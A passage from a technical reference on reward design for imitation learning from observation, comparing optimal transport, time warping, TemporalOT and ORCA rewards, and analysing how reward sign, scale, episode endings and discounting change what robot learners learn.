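The most common rule is *optimal transport*. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn et al., 2026) compares it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. The two piles are the rollout and the demonstration. Each of the rollout's T frames holds 1/T of the sand, and each of the demonstration's N frames must receive 1/N.

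A *matching matrix* μ records the plan, with μ(t, j) the amount that goes from learner frame t to demonstration frame j. If d(t, j) is the distance between those two frames, usually measured between their embeddings, the cheapest plan minimises

Σₜ Σⱼ μ(t, j) d(t, j), where Σⱼ μ(t, j) = 1/T for every t and Σₜ μ(t, j) = 1/N for every j.

The reward for a step is minus that step's share of the cost:

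r_t = −Σⱼ μ(t, j) d(t, j).

These rewards add up to minus the total cost, so without discounting, the highest return goes to the rollout that is cheapest to match.

Suppose the demonstration visits positions 0, 1 and 2, and the learner's five frames are at 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The learner reaches the goal as fast as the demonstrator did and stays there. One of the cheapest plans is:

| Learner frames | To position 0 | To position 1 | To position 2 | Cost |
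|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, at 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame 2, at 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Frames 3–5, at 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The total cost is 0.40, although the learner did nothing wrong. It spent three-fifths of its time at position 2, where the demonstrator spent one-third, so the surplus has to be matched to other positions.

A different plan has the same total cost of 0.40 but gives frame 2 a reward of 0 instead of −0.13, so minimising the total cost doesn't always determine the individual rewards. Most implementations add an *entropy* term that favours spreading the sand out. This leaves a single best plan, which the Sinkhorn algorithm can approximate quickly, but it also makes the pairing of frames less distinct. The worked examples in this section omit the entropy term.

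Zhu and colleagues explain why transport appeals to imitation researchers. Early in training, the learner often visits states that the demonstrator never visited. A classifier can then tell the learner's states from the demonstrator's so easily that its output gives almost no guidance, whereas the transport cost still falls as the learner gets closer to the demonstrator.

### Simulated running and real robots

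Earlier transport methods often also relied on a learned classifier. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) introduces OOPS, a method without one. OOPS treats each pair of successive states as one item to be moved, computes the matching after every rollout, and passes the resulting rewards to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

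OOPS used a single recording of a trained agent, without its actions, and reached 95% to 105% of that agent's return on four simulated bodies that hop, walk or run. On a fifth, a humanoid, it reached 74%. With a different learning algorithm, the same reward reached only 16% on the humanoid, so a poor result isn't necessarily caused by the reward. Using ten recordings instead of one did not help.

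In *Teach a Robot to FISH*, Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023) used optimal transport to compute rewards for three real robots (an arm, a four-fingered hand and a mobile robot with a gripper). For each of nine tasks, such as flipping a bagel, inserting a key or opening a door, they recorded at most a minute of demonstrations and allowed up to 20 minutes of practice with the object or robot in new positions. The success rate averaged 93% across the tasks, with five or ten trials for each.

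The transport reward only partly explains FISH's results. FISH starts from a base policy that replays the demonstrator's actions or looks up those of similar frames, and reinforcement learning adds only small corrections. In tests without a base policy on two tasks, the robot failed all ten trials of each. An earlier method, ROT, also uses a transport reward but retrains the whole policy, and it averaged 24% success on the nine tasks. FISH's image encoder was also trained by behavioural cloning, so the system uses the demonstrator's actions even though the reward formula does not. The base policy already goes through the task in the right order, which may have hidden the main weakness of the transport reward.

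### What a bag of frames leaves out

That weakness is that nothing in the matching matrix depends on temporal order. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* illustrates this with a ring of cells. The demonstrator and one learner go round clockwise, while another learner visits the same cells anticlockwise. Transport gives both learners the same reward because it compares only which cells they visited and for how long.

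The line of positions shows the same thing. A learner that moves backwards from the goal, through positions 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, has the same five frames as the learner that completed the task, so its transport cost is also 0.40. A learner that stops halfway, at 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, has a transport cost of 0.47. Transport therefore ranks the reversed rollout equal to the complete one and above the stalled one.

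Zhu and colleagues list three places to encode temporal order: the items being moved, the distance between them, and the set of allowed pairings. OOPS uses the first by moving pairs of successive states, which have a direction. In the example on the line, let the distance between two transitions be the distance between their starting points plus the distance between their end points. The reversed rollout now has a transport cost of 1.5 and the complete one 1.0, which corrects the ranking of those two, but the stalled rollout has the lowest cost, 0.75. Short-range order may be enough for running, where the same few movements recur and there is no final stage to reach, but a task with a beginning and an end needs more than that.

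Under optimal transport, a step's reward can depend on what the learner does later. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* that this can make training less stable, because most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the same action in the same state earns the same reward on average.

### Time warping and stalling

*Dynamic time warping*, which engineers developed to recognise spoken words, pairs the frames of two sequences in order. It pairs the first frames together and the last frames together, and never moves backwards in either sequence. A frame can be paired with several frames in the other sequence, so a slow learner can still match a fast demonstrator. On the line, the distance is 0 for the complete rollout, 1 for the stalled one and 6 for the reversed one.

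This ranking is right, but the penalty for stalling is small and doesn't grow. A learner that waits at position 1 for 400 steps still gets a penalty of only 1, because every frame except the last can pair with the demonstrator's frame at position 1.

Stalling can even earn a higher reward than moving when the demonstration's frames are far apart. Suppose the demonstration has two frames, at positions 0 and 6, and the learner moves one position per step. It passes through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, whose distances from the nearer frame are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, a total of 9. If the learner never leaves position 0, only its last frame adds to the total, which is 6. Learners trained with this reward do get stuck. In the Meta-World simulator, which sets tasks for a robot arm, one that was supposed to pull a lever stopped at an intermediate stage.

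### TemporalOT and equal pace

TemporalOT, a reward from Fu and colleagues, uses optimal transport but lets learner frame t match only demonstration frames t − 10 to t + 10. It also measures distance over three successive frames instead of one, which reduces noise. The restriction assumes that the learner and the demonstrator move at about the same speed.

On nine Meta-World tasks, with two video demonstrations each, TemporalOT had an average success rate of 61.1%. Plain transport reached 27.8% or 35.5%, depending on the discount factor, and a version that adjusts the discount factor during training (covered in the next section) reached 35.9%. TemporalOT did worse than some of its rivals at pushing a small cylinder. In typical failures, the arm copied the demonstrated movement without gripping the object, as in the example of the hand and the bottle.

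Fu and colleagues tested the assumption of equal pace by removing frames from the demonstrations. On the basketball task, success fell from 94.4% with the original recording to 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple and 43.8% at quadruple. They attribute this to missing information in the shorter recordings. The mismatch in pace may also have contributed, and this test can't separate the two causes.

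Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, asked whether the transport calculation is necessary at all. They trained learners on the same nine tasks with simpler rewards:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest demonstration frame, at any time | 0% |
| Plain transport | 43.5% |
| Distance to the frame with the same step number | 45.9% |
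| The same, smoothed over neighbouring steps | 48.8% |
| TemporalOT | 50.0% |

The third reward uses the same pairing as the bottle formula, and with smoothing it almost equals TemporalOT. When the learner and the demonstration move at the same pace, most of the benefit seems to come from comparing similar moments, regardless of how the reward pairs them. The first reward failed completely, which is consistent with the earlier example of the arm that scores perfectly without touching the bottle. TemporalOT led plain transport by only 6.5 percentage points here, compared with at least 25 in the original paper.

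Dong and colleagues also labelled stored datasets with these kinds of reward. With a strong, well-tuned learning algorithm, the differences between the rewards nearly disappeared on simulated running and walking. Algorithms for stored data usually keep the policy close to recorded behaviour, which probably leaves less room to exploit a bad reward. The order of frames mattered more as the number of demonstrations rose to 20, because a frame could then resemble different stages of different demonstrations.

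### Covering every frame in order

The ring example comes from a paper that proposes a different reward, ORCA ("ordered coverage alignment"). Under ORCA, a rollout should earn more if it passes through the demonstrated stages in the right order, and more if it completes more of them. It shouldn't have to match the demonstration's pace.

Every demonstration frame counts as a subgoal. The degree to which the learner is at subgoal j at step t is

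P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(t, j)),

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance. The constant λ sets how fast it falls. The *coverage* C(t, j) represents the probability that the learner has passed through subgoals 1 to j in order by step t. There are two ways for that to be true. The learner may have done it by the previous step, with probability C(t − 1, j). Or it may have covered the first j − 1 subgoals and be at subgoal j now, which gives C(t, j − 1) P(t, j). ORCA takes the larger value:

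C(t, j) = max{P(t, j) · C(t, j − 1), C(t − 1, j)}.

For the first subgoal, C(t, 1) is simply the best match so far. The reward is

r_t = C(t, N − 1) P(t, N),

the coverage of everything before the last frame, multiplied by how well the learner matches the last frame now. Coverage never falls, so using C(t, N) as the reward would go on paying a learner that touched the goal once and left. The factor P(t, N) makes it stay.

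On the line, with λ = 1, the complete rollout is at position 1 on its second step. It has covered the first two subgoals perfectly, so C(2, 2) = 1. It is one position from the goal, so P(2, 3) = exp(−1) = 0.37, and the reward is 0.37. From the third step on, it is at the goal and its reward is 1 per step. The reversed rollout starts at the goal, so P(1, 3) = 1, but its coverage of the first two subgoals is exp(−2) × exp(−1) = 0.05, which makes its first reward 0.05.

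| Rollout | ORCA rewards | ORCA return | Transport cost | Time-warping cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.05, 0.37, 1, 1, 1 | 3.42 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Stalled: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.05, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 | 1.52 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Reversed: 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.14, 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 6 |

Higher returns and lower costs are better. The returns are undiscounted and use the unrounded rewards. Only ORCA clearly separates all three rollouts and, if they continue, keeps widening the gap between the complete rollout and the stalled one, by 0.63 per step.

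Substituting the formula for C into itself shows what it measures:

C(t, j) = max exp(−λ [d(t₁, 1) + d(t₂, 2) + … + d(tⱼ, j)]), over all steps t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ tⱼ ≤ t.

Each demonstration frame is matched to the learner frame that fits it best, subject to order, and unmatched learner frames don't reduce the reward. The learner can therefore travel between distant subgoals without penalty. In the example with frames at 0 and 6, a learner that travels from 0 to 6 earns 1.58, while one that stays at 0 earns 0.02.

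The expanded formula also shows how ORCA handles loops and pauses in a demonstration. Loops cause little trouble, because if the demonstration goes 0, 1, 0, 1, the learner has to return to 0 to cover the third frame. Matching an unordered bag of frames would not require that return. ORCA ignores pauses, because a single learner frame can cover any number of consecutive identical demonstration frames.

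Ignoring pauses is useful if the demonstrator was only hesitating, but it would be harmful in the earlier example, where the robot has to press a switch while it pauses at position 2. If positions are the only measurement, a learner that goes straight past the switch and reaches the end a step early gets a total reward of about 3.1, while one that copies the pause gets about 2.1. The bottle formula did reward the pause.

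### Tests on uneven demonstrations

The ORCA team trained learners on ten Meta-World tasks, using one video per task. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. They also gave TemporalOT a stretched window, which let it handle a demonstrator who was uniformly faster or slower, but not one who changed speed.

This is hard for transport because it gives every frame an equal share of the rollout. After the acceleration, between 56% and 71% of the frames show the first fifth of the task, so the rollout that matches best spends more than half its steps on that fifth and may run out of steps before the end. In one test, the TemporalOT learner opened a door so slowly that it failed, while the ORCA learner finished.

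In a second set of tests, a simulated humanoid had to move its arms into four poses without falling over. Each demonstration was ten frames interpolated between the first pose and the last, too fast for a real body to follow. Every method also received a reward for standing upright, so these results don't come from the demonstrations alone.

| Reward | Uneven pace, Meta-World | Matching pace, Meta-World | Humanoid |
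|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA after training on TemporalOT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| Checkpoints with a similarity threshold | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Plain transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| Time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |

The Meta-World scores are returns under the simulator's own success signal, divided by the expert's return. The humanoid scores are the number of successful steps in a rollout of at most 120 steps.

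When the pace is uneven, ORCA's advantage is far too large to be chance, but about nine-tenths of its total comes from five of the ten tasks. It learned almost nothing on pushing a cylinder, inserting a block or placing a basketball. The success signal also counts every step after the task is done, so, like ORCA's own reward, it favours learners that finish early and stay in the completed state. A transport learner that succeeded late would get little credit, so some of the gap may reflect speed more than an inability to do the task.

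When the demonstration's pace matched the learner's, plain optimal transport came within 0.10 of the best version of ORCA and beat ORCA alone. Someone with a well-timed recording would therefore gain much less from switching to ORCA.

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* reports a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching reward for the humanoid, but that figure compares ORCA with TemporalOT, and plain transport did better than TemporalOT on this task. Compared with plain transport, the improvement is about threefold for pretrained ORCA and about fourfold for ORCA alone. On one of the four poses, with both arms down, plain transport scored 30.4, close to the 33.4 of pretrained ORCA and above the 19.7 of ORCA alone.

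### Where ordered coverage fails

In the stick-push task, the robot has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. With a well-timed demonstration, ORCA alone scored 0 because the robot went directly to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. Its arm had started close to the stick, so the early frames counted as partly covered, and the robot got more reward by hurrying to the later frames than by covering the early ones properly.

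For example, suppose that a robot without the stick matches three of the frames at 0.9 and the rest at 1, so its coverage is 0.9³, or 0.73. If it reaches the final position with 70 steps left, it earns about 51 over those steps. A robot that takes the time to grip the stick and arrives with 40 steps left earns 40. Both rollouts match the frames in order. The failure comes from an encoder whose outputs differ little between holding the stick and being near it, and from a reward for arriving early.

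The ORCA team's remedy is to train on TemporalOT for the first half of the steps, which teaches the robot to spend time on every stage, and then switch to ORCA, which speeds it up. This raised the stick-push score from 0 to 0.48. Across the tests, however, it helped only where TemporalOT already achieved something. The average rose from 0.33 to 0.57 with matching pace and showed no real difference with uneven pace, while the humanoid's score fell from 62.7 to 43.3. A designer therefore has to know whether TemporalOT is working before deciding to use it, and that requires a measure of success other than the two rewards.

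Unreachable subgoals are a more basic problem, because ORCA multiplies coverage across frames. If the learner can never get closer than distance 3 to one demonstration frame, its coverage of that frame is at most exp(−3), or about 0.05. Every later reward is multiplied by that number, so the learner has almost no incentive to finish the task. The YouTube method lets the agent skip a checkpoint, but ORCA doesn't let it skip a frame. The ORCA team suggests identifying the reachable subgoals during training, but leaves this to future work.

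Small errors also multiply. A learner that matches each of 50 frames at 0.95 has a coverage of 0.08. Long recordings therefore need either a precise encoder or a smaller λ, but a smaller λ reduces the penalty for skipping a stage.

### Successors

*FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) uses transport to compare a short stretch of the rollout, rather than the whole recording, with several randomly chosen stretches of the demonstrations. It gives the most weight to the ones that match best, so a learner that is half a stride out of step with one stretch can still match another. The method also computes directly how each action affects the reward, which requires a differentiable simulator.

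On four simulated bodies, a version of FOCUS had the highest average return for a fixed amount of practice. OOPS was competitive on two of them but fell far short on a humanoid driven by 152 muscles. All the tasks were walking or running. The reward doesn't make the learner move on from one stretch to the next, so in a task with stages, the learner could keep matching the first stage by repeating it. Cândido Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that their matching is local and can favour fragments.

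Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) build directly on ORCA in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*. They start with a robot policy that succeeds about 40% of the time, record 500 of its rollouts, and use matching scores to decide which of two short segments is better. The policy then learns from these preferences. The training uses recorded actions, so it isn't imitation from observation, but the paper provides another comparison of the matching rules.

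Luu and colleagues found that adding up ORCA's scores over a segment gives misleading preferences. Ten steps of standing at the goal add up to 10, while a segment in which the robot completes most of the task, raising its score from 0 to 0.9, may add up to only half as much. They therefore rate each segment by the change in ORCA's score from start to end, which gives 0 for the first segment and 0.9 for the second.

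| Matching rule | Sum of scores | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 46.7% | 74.5% |
| Time warping | 61.7% | 58.1% |
| TemporalOT | 42.2% | 58.0% |

These are success rates after training, averaged over five simulated manipulation tasks. With summed scores, time warping beat ORCA by 15 points, the reverse of the Meta-World result. ORCA's advantage therefore depends on how the designer converts its score into a training signal. On the three simpler tasks, preferences based on changes in score worked about as well as preferences based on the simulator's own detailed reward, except for one of the two kinds of policy on one task. On the two harder tasks, where the simulator rewards only success, preferences based on changes in score worked better.

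ORCA's reward can fall, although Luu and colleagues describe its score as never falling. Their description is true of coverage, but the reward also depends on how close the learner currently is to the last frame. In the reversed rollout above, the reward drops from 0.14 to 0.05 on the final step. This is useful because a segment in which the robot abandons the goal then gets a negative score.

They expect difficulty with tasks that require temporarily moving away from the goal. Suppose the demonstrator draws back from position 0 to −1 before moving to 2. A learner that copies the first move covers another subgoal but ends up further from the last one. These two effects cancel, so its score stays at 0.05, the same as if it had stood still.

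## How sign, scale, episode endings and discounting change what is learned

In the tests by Luu and colleagues, ORCA produced better policies than time warping when the reward was the change in ORCA's score, and worse ones when the reward was the sum. Distances raise the same issue, because the designer still has to turn a measured distance into a reward for each step, decide what happens when a rollout ends, and choose a discount factor. Each choice can reverse what the learner learns.

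### One distance, two opposite lessons

Suppose d measures the mismatch with the demonstration, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. A rollout ends when the learner succeeds or falls, or after 100 steps. One designer uses 1 − d as the reward and another uses −d.

| Rollout | Steps | d at each step | Return with 1 − d | Return with −d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes quickly | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Finishes slowly | 20 | 0.3 | 14 | −6 |
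| Hovers near the goal | 100 | 0.1 | 90 | −10 |
| Falls | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

With a reward of 1 − d, the learner does best by hovering near the goal without ever reaching it. With −d, it does best by finishing quickly, but if it can't yet do that, it loses less by falling at once than by finishing slowly.

The two rewards differ by 1 per step, so the two returns differ by the length of the rollout. If every rollout lasted 100 steps, the difference would always be 100 and wouldn't affect how rollouts are ranked. When the learner can influence the length, the extra 1 per step rewards it for continuing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the effect of positive rewards *survival bias* and that of negative rewards *termination bias*.

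Either bias can be useful. *DeepMimic*'s tracking rewards are all positive and its rollouts end at a fall, so a character that falls loses all the reward it could have received afterwards. If the rewards had been negative errors under the same termination rule, falling would have let the character avoid further penalties.

### Scoring the time after the end

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) traced these biases in adversarial imitation to the reward after a rollout ends, which most implementations set to zero without comment. If c is the classifier's probability that a transition came from the demonstrator, the common reward −log(1 − c) is never negative and log c is never positive. The reward log c − log(1 − c) can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the learner, so the learner may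 end rollouts early.

Their example has two states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A perfect classifier gives c = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, c = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and c = 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − c) and γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because the step back, which has zero reward, lets the learner collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice.

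The remedy adds an *absorbing state*, which the learner enters when a rollout ends and never leaves. Kostrikov and colleagues add this state to the demonstrations as well as the rollouts, and the classifier learns a reward r_a for it. The return from the last step T onwards becomes

r_T + γr_a + γ²r_a + … = r_T + γr_a / (1 − γ).

If the demonstrator's rollouts end in success, reaching the absorbing state is typical of the demonstrator, and the classifier can reward it. The team let the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate the absorbing state's value from experience, because using the formula for that value directly made training much less stable.

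In a simulated task where a one-legged robot has to hop without falling, they replaced the classifier with one that output 0.5 for everything, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without using any demonstrations, the robot still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence of imitation. On tasks where a simulated arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the version with a learned reward for the absorbing state quickly learned to imitate them.

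Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) confirmed the effect in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, better behaviour tended to make episodes longer. On these tasks, the reward −log(1 − c) did much better than the others, but adding absorbing states removed its advantage.

A designer can apply the same idea to a fixed formula by continuing to score the final state until the time limit. Suppose a finished task has d = 0 and a fallen learner has d = 1. Over the full 100 steps, the returns in the earlier example become:

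| Rollout | Return with 1 − d | Return with −d |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes quickly | 100 | 0 |
| Finishes slowly | 94 | −6 |
| Hovers near the goal | 90 | −10 |
| Falls | 0 | −100 |

Both rewards now rank the rollouts in the same, sensible order.

However, the score for the final state has to separate success from failure. In Kostrikov and colleagues' version, all absorbing states are identical, with one number marking the rollout as over and the rest set to zero, so a bottle on the mark and a bottle on the floor would lead to the same absorbing state. The 2020 paper on neutral rewards lists tasks with several possible endings as a weakness of the method. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds the practical drawback that someone has to modify each environment to include the extra states.

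*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a simple check for these biases. In two of the tasks, the agent can end the episode early, and every step earns 1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward short or long episodes does well on one and badly on the other.

### The level of progress or its change

Let p(t) be an estimate of progress at step t, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. A designer can reward its level, p(t), or its change, p(t) − p(t − 1).

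If success ends the rollout, rewarding the level of progress creates the hovering problem, in which a learner can earn more by holding partial progress than by finishing. With a limit of 100 steps, a learner that progresses steadily and finishes on the last step earns 50.5, while one that holds 0.9 throughout earns 90. With a limit of 1,000 steps, they earn 500.5 and 900. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains visual agents on long tasks, proves that this incentive to hover grows in proportion to the time limit.

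Changes add up differently. Without discounting, they total the final progress minus the initial progress, however long the rollout takes. *ViStep-RL* also proves that this is essentially the only safe form. Let F(a, b) be the reward for moving from progress a to progress b, and require every loop to earn zero in total. Write h(x) for F(0, x). Going from 0 to x and back must earn nothing, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to a to b to 0 then gives

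h(a) + F(a, b) − h(b) = 0, so F(a, b) = h(b) − h(a).

Any other reward that depends only on the two progress values gives the learner a positive or negative total reward for some loop. The theorem does not cover RARM's reward for new highs, because that reward also depends on the best progress so far.

Discounting complicates matters. For a rollout that never ends, the discounted sum of the changes is

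[p(1) − p(0)] + γ[p(2) − p(1)] + γ²[p(3) − p(2)] + …

Each p(t) after the start appears twice, once with weight γᵗ⁻¹ and once with weight −γᵗ. The difference between these weights is (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, so the sum equals

−p(0) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹p(t), with t running from 1.

The learner can't affect the initial progress p(0), so rewarding changes in progress ranks policies exactly as rewarding the level of progress does. Both rewards favour reaching high progress early and staying there. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Robo-Dopamine* and call it a "semantic trap", because a learner may stay in a high-progress state instead of completing the task.

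A learner rewarded for changes in p can still stop short of the goal, but only when finishing is risky, so this problem is narrower than hovering. If the rollout ends at step T, the last change leaves a term γᵀ⁻¹p(T) in the return, which equals what the learner would have received by holding p(T) forever. The learner therefore loses nothing by finishing, as if the designer had already scored the absorbing state. Risk changes this. Suppose a robot holds a key at a lock, with p = 0.9. Pushing the key in works 80% of the time and raises p to 1, but otherwise the key drops and p falls to 0.2 and stays there. Ignoring the one-step delay, trying is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the robot does better by holding still at 0.9, even though someone who wants the door open would want it to try.

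Tan and colleagues instead use γp(t + 1) − p(t), the shaping term from earlier in this reference, and add a reward of 1 for completion. With γ = 0.99, holding still at 0.9 now gives a reward of −0.009 per step, which removes the advantage of waiting. On three real-robot tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with this form of shaping and 41.3% without it. Without it, the robot tended to reach a "good-enough" state and stop there. However, the completion reward depends on the same progress estimate and is given when that estimate reaches 0.95, so an error near the end could reward a failure. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the same kind of term to a reward from the environment, and warns that the estimate must fall when the robot loses something it had achieved.

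### Scale and completion bonuses

Multiplying an entire reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, but multiplying only one of its terms can. With the reward 1 − d in the first table, a completion bonus has to exceed 80 to make finishing quickly better than hovering. If the time limit rises to 1,000 steps, the bonus has to exceed 890.

Rewarding changes in progress avoids this dependence on the time limit, because the undiscounted rewards can't total more than 1. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, combines such rewards with one-time completion bonuses. *Fiatlux* notes that an installed bulb stays in its socket, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for waiting. TimeRewarder also rewards changes in progress, and Liu and colleagues found that its performance was not sensitive to the weight of the success bonus.

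*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which rollout scores best. For example, a large bonus for gripping the bottle could make a firm but awkward grip score higher than one that lets the arm finish the task.

### Saturation and thresholds

Many engineered rewards pass the error through a function that *saturates*, or flattens out. This limits the effect of a single bad frame, but it also determines the range of errors over which an improvement noticeably changes the reward. One of the tracking terms in *PHUMA* is exp(−d²/σ²), with σ = 0.3 metres. The table shows how much reward the learner gains by reducing its error by one centimetre under this term and under a narrower version.

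| Error before the improvement | Gain with σ = 30 cm | Gain with σ = 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 20 cm | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| 10 cm | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 2 cm | 0.003 | 0.109 |

This trade-off led Canh and colleagues to combine a wide exponential with a narrow one. *Agility Meets Stability* (2025), a controller for humanoid robots, instead adjusts σ during training, separately for each motion and for different parts of the body. The same movement can then receive different rewards at different points in training, so this reward isn't fixed in the sense used earlier.

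A threshold goes further and gives no reward below a chosen quality of match, so improvements below it earn nothing, as with the corrected Mario reward. *Reward-Zero* (2026) uses a smooth version, an S-shaped function of progress that stays near zero far from the goal and rises around a chosen completion level. This strengthens the reward signal during the final approach. But the function remains high while the agent stays near the goal, so if success ended the episode, hovering there could again earn more reward than finishing.

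### Learning the early steps first

Even a reward with a sensible sign and scale can lead a learner to skip an essential early step. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, studied a simulated arm that had to pick up a basketball and drop it in a basket. The arm quickly learned to grasp the ball when the demonstration ended at the grasp, but when given the whole demonstration, it swept the ball away and moved its empty gripper to the basket. The robot in Burnwal and colleagues' example makes the same mistake when it moves near the box without its pen.

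The arm did sometimes lift the ball while exploring, but it soon dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. Its later frames then matched the demonstration worse than those of the empty gripper. With illustrative rewards for a 100-step rollout, the comparison looks like this:

| Rollout | Reward per step, steps 1–30 | Reward per step, steps 31–100 | Return, γ = 0.99 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
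| Sweeps the ball away, then follows the path | −0.5 | −0.2 | −20.5 | −4.9 |
| Lifts the ball, then gets stuck | −0.1 | −0.8 | −32.5 | −1.3 |

With γ = 0.99, training discourages the only behaviour that could lead to success. With γ = 0.9, the later rewards hardly count at the start of the rollout, so lifting the ball looks better. But if the discount factor stays low, the learner gives later rewards too little weight to handle the rest of the task well.

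The method of Liu and colleagues therefore starts with a low discount factor and raises it as the learner progresses. A *progress recogniser* matches each rollout frame to the demonstration frame it most resembles. If the matching frame numbers are 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, the longest increasing sequence it can pick out without reordering them has five numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. A long sequence means the learner went through the demonstrated stages in roughly the right order.

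The recogniser keeps a count k of the steps that the learner has mastered. It raises k by one when the learner's sequence over the first k + 1 steps is at least 90% as long as the shortest one between two demonstrations. The discount factor is then

γ = 0.2^(1/k),

which gives a reward k steps ahead a weight of 0.2. For k = 10, γ is 0.85, and for k = 100 it is 0.98. Because the standard comes from comparing demonstrations with one another, the method needs at least two.

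Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine Meta-World tasks, using optimal transport for the rewards and ten demonstrations per task. The learner received no success signal. The method had the best final success rate on seven tasks and learned faster on all but door locking, where every method did badly. It also consistently beat fixed discount factors of 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, and generally beat schedules that raised the factor at a preset rate. In the basketball task, the factor stopped rising, as intended, while the arm learned to grasp and lift the ball.

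Later tests are less favourable. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the schedule barely improved on the better fixed discount factor. TimeRewarder, which has the same first author as the scheduling paper, varied the starting positions of the robot and objects much more widely, and both plain transport and the scheduled version performed poorly. Liu and colleagues explain that nearly identical starts had let these methods succeed by matching superficial appearance. Scheduling can't correct that, because the recogniser and the reward use the same distance between images. If that distance ignores the ball, an empty gripper following the right path can register as a mastered grasp.

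### Searching for the last step automatically

People chose all the conversions from measurement to reward described so far. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let a program search for one. Their input is x, the log ratio of how often the demonstrator and the learner make a given move in a given state. The search began with four known functions. A language model combined pairs of them into new ones, written as code, and the team trained a policy with each candidate. Candidates scored well if the resulting rollouts had a low transport distance from the demonstrations. After 200 candidates and three hours on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, the best was

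r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1].

The table compares it with three of the functions that the search started from.

| x | x itself | −log(1 − c) | log c | Discovered function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0.13 | −2.13 | 0.002 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.31 | −1.31 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.31 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 0.86 |

On the game used for the search, the discovered function reduced the distance from the demonstrations by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5%, compared with −log(1 − c), the best of the four original functions. It also did significantly better than all four on two other simple games. On five simulated control tasks, its mean was significantly higher, but its median was slightly below that of x. The main comparisons changed only this function, so they are good evidence that the last step matters.

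The results also match the expected effect of episode endings. In the games, where episodes vary in length, x and log c did badly, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to end the game early. On the control tasks, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, x was one of the strongest choices.

Chirra and colleagues attribute the discovered function's success partly to saturation. Nearly random behaviour had values of x around −2, where the discovered function gives almost no reward but −log(1 − c) still gives 0.13. Replacing the function with either of its two S-shaped parts, which give such behaviour more reward, lowered performance. A second search on the same game produced functions of a similar shape.

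The advantage depended on how the team regularised the classifier. Across five settings, including no regularisation, the discovered function beat −log(1 − c) in three and lost in two. The function is positive everywhere, so it rewards the learner for prolonging an episode. This suits games in which the player has to survive, and it makes no difference when all episodes have the same length. None of the test tasks ended as soon as the agent succeeded, the condition under which Kostrikov and colleagues' robot arm failed with an always-positive reward.

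## Testing whether an engineered reward agrees with the task

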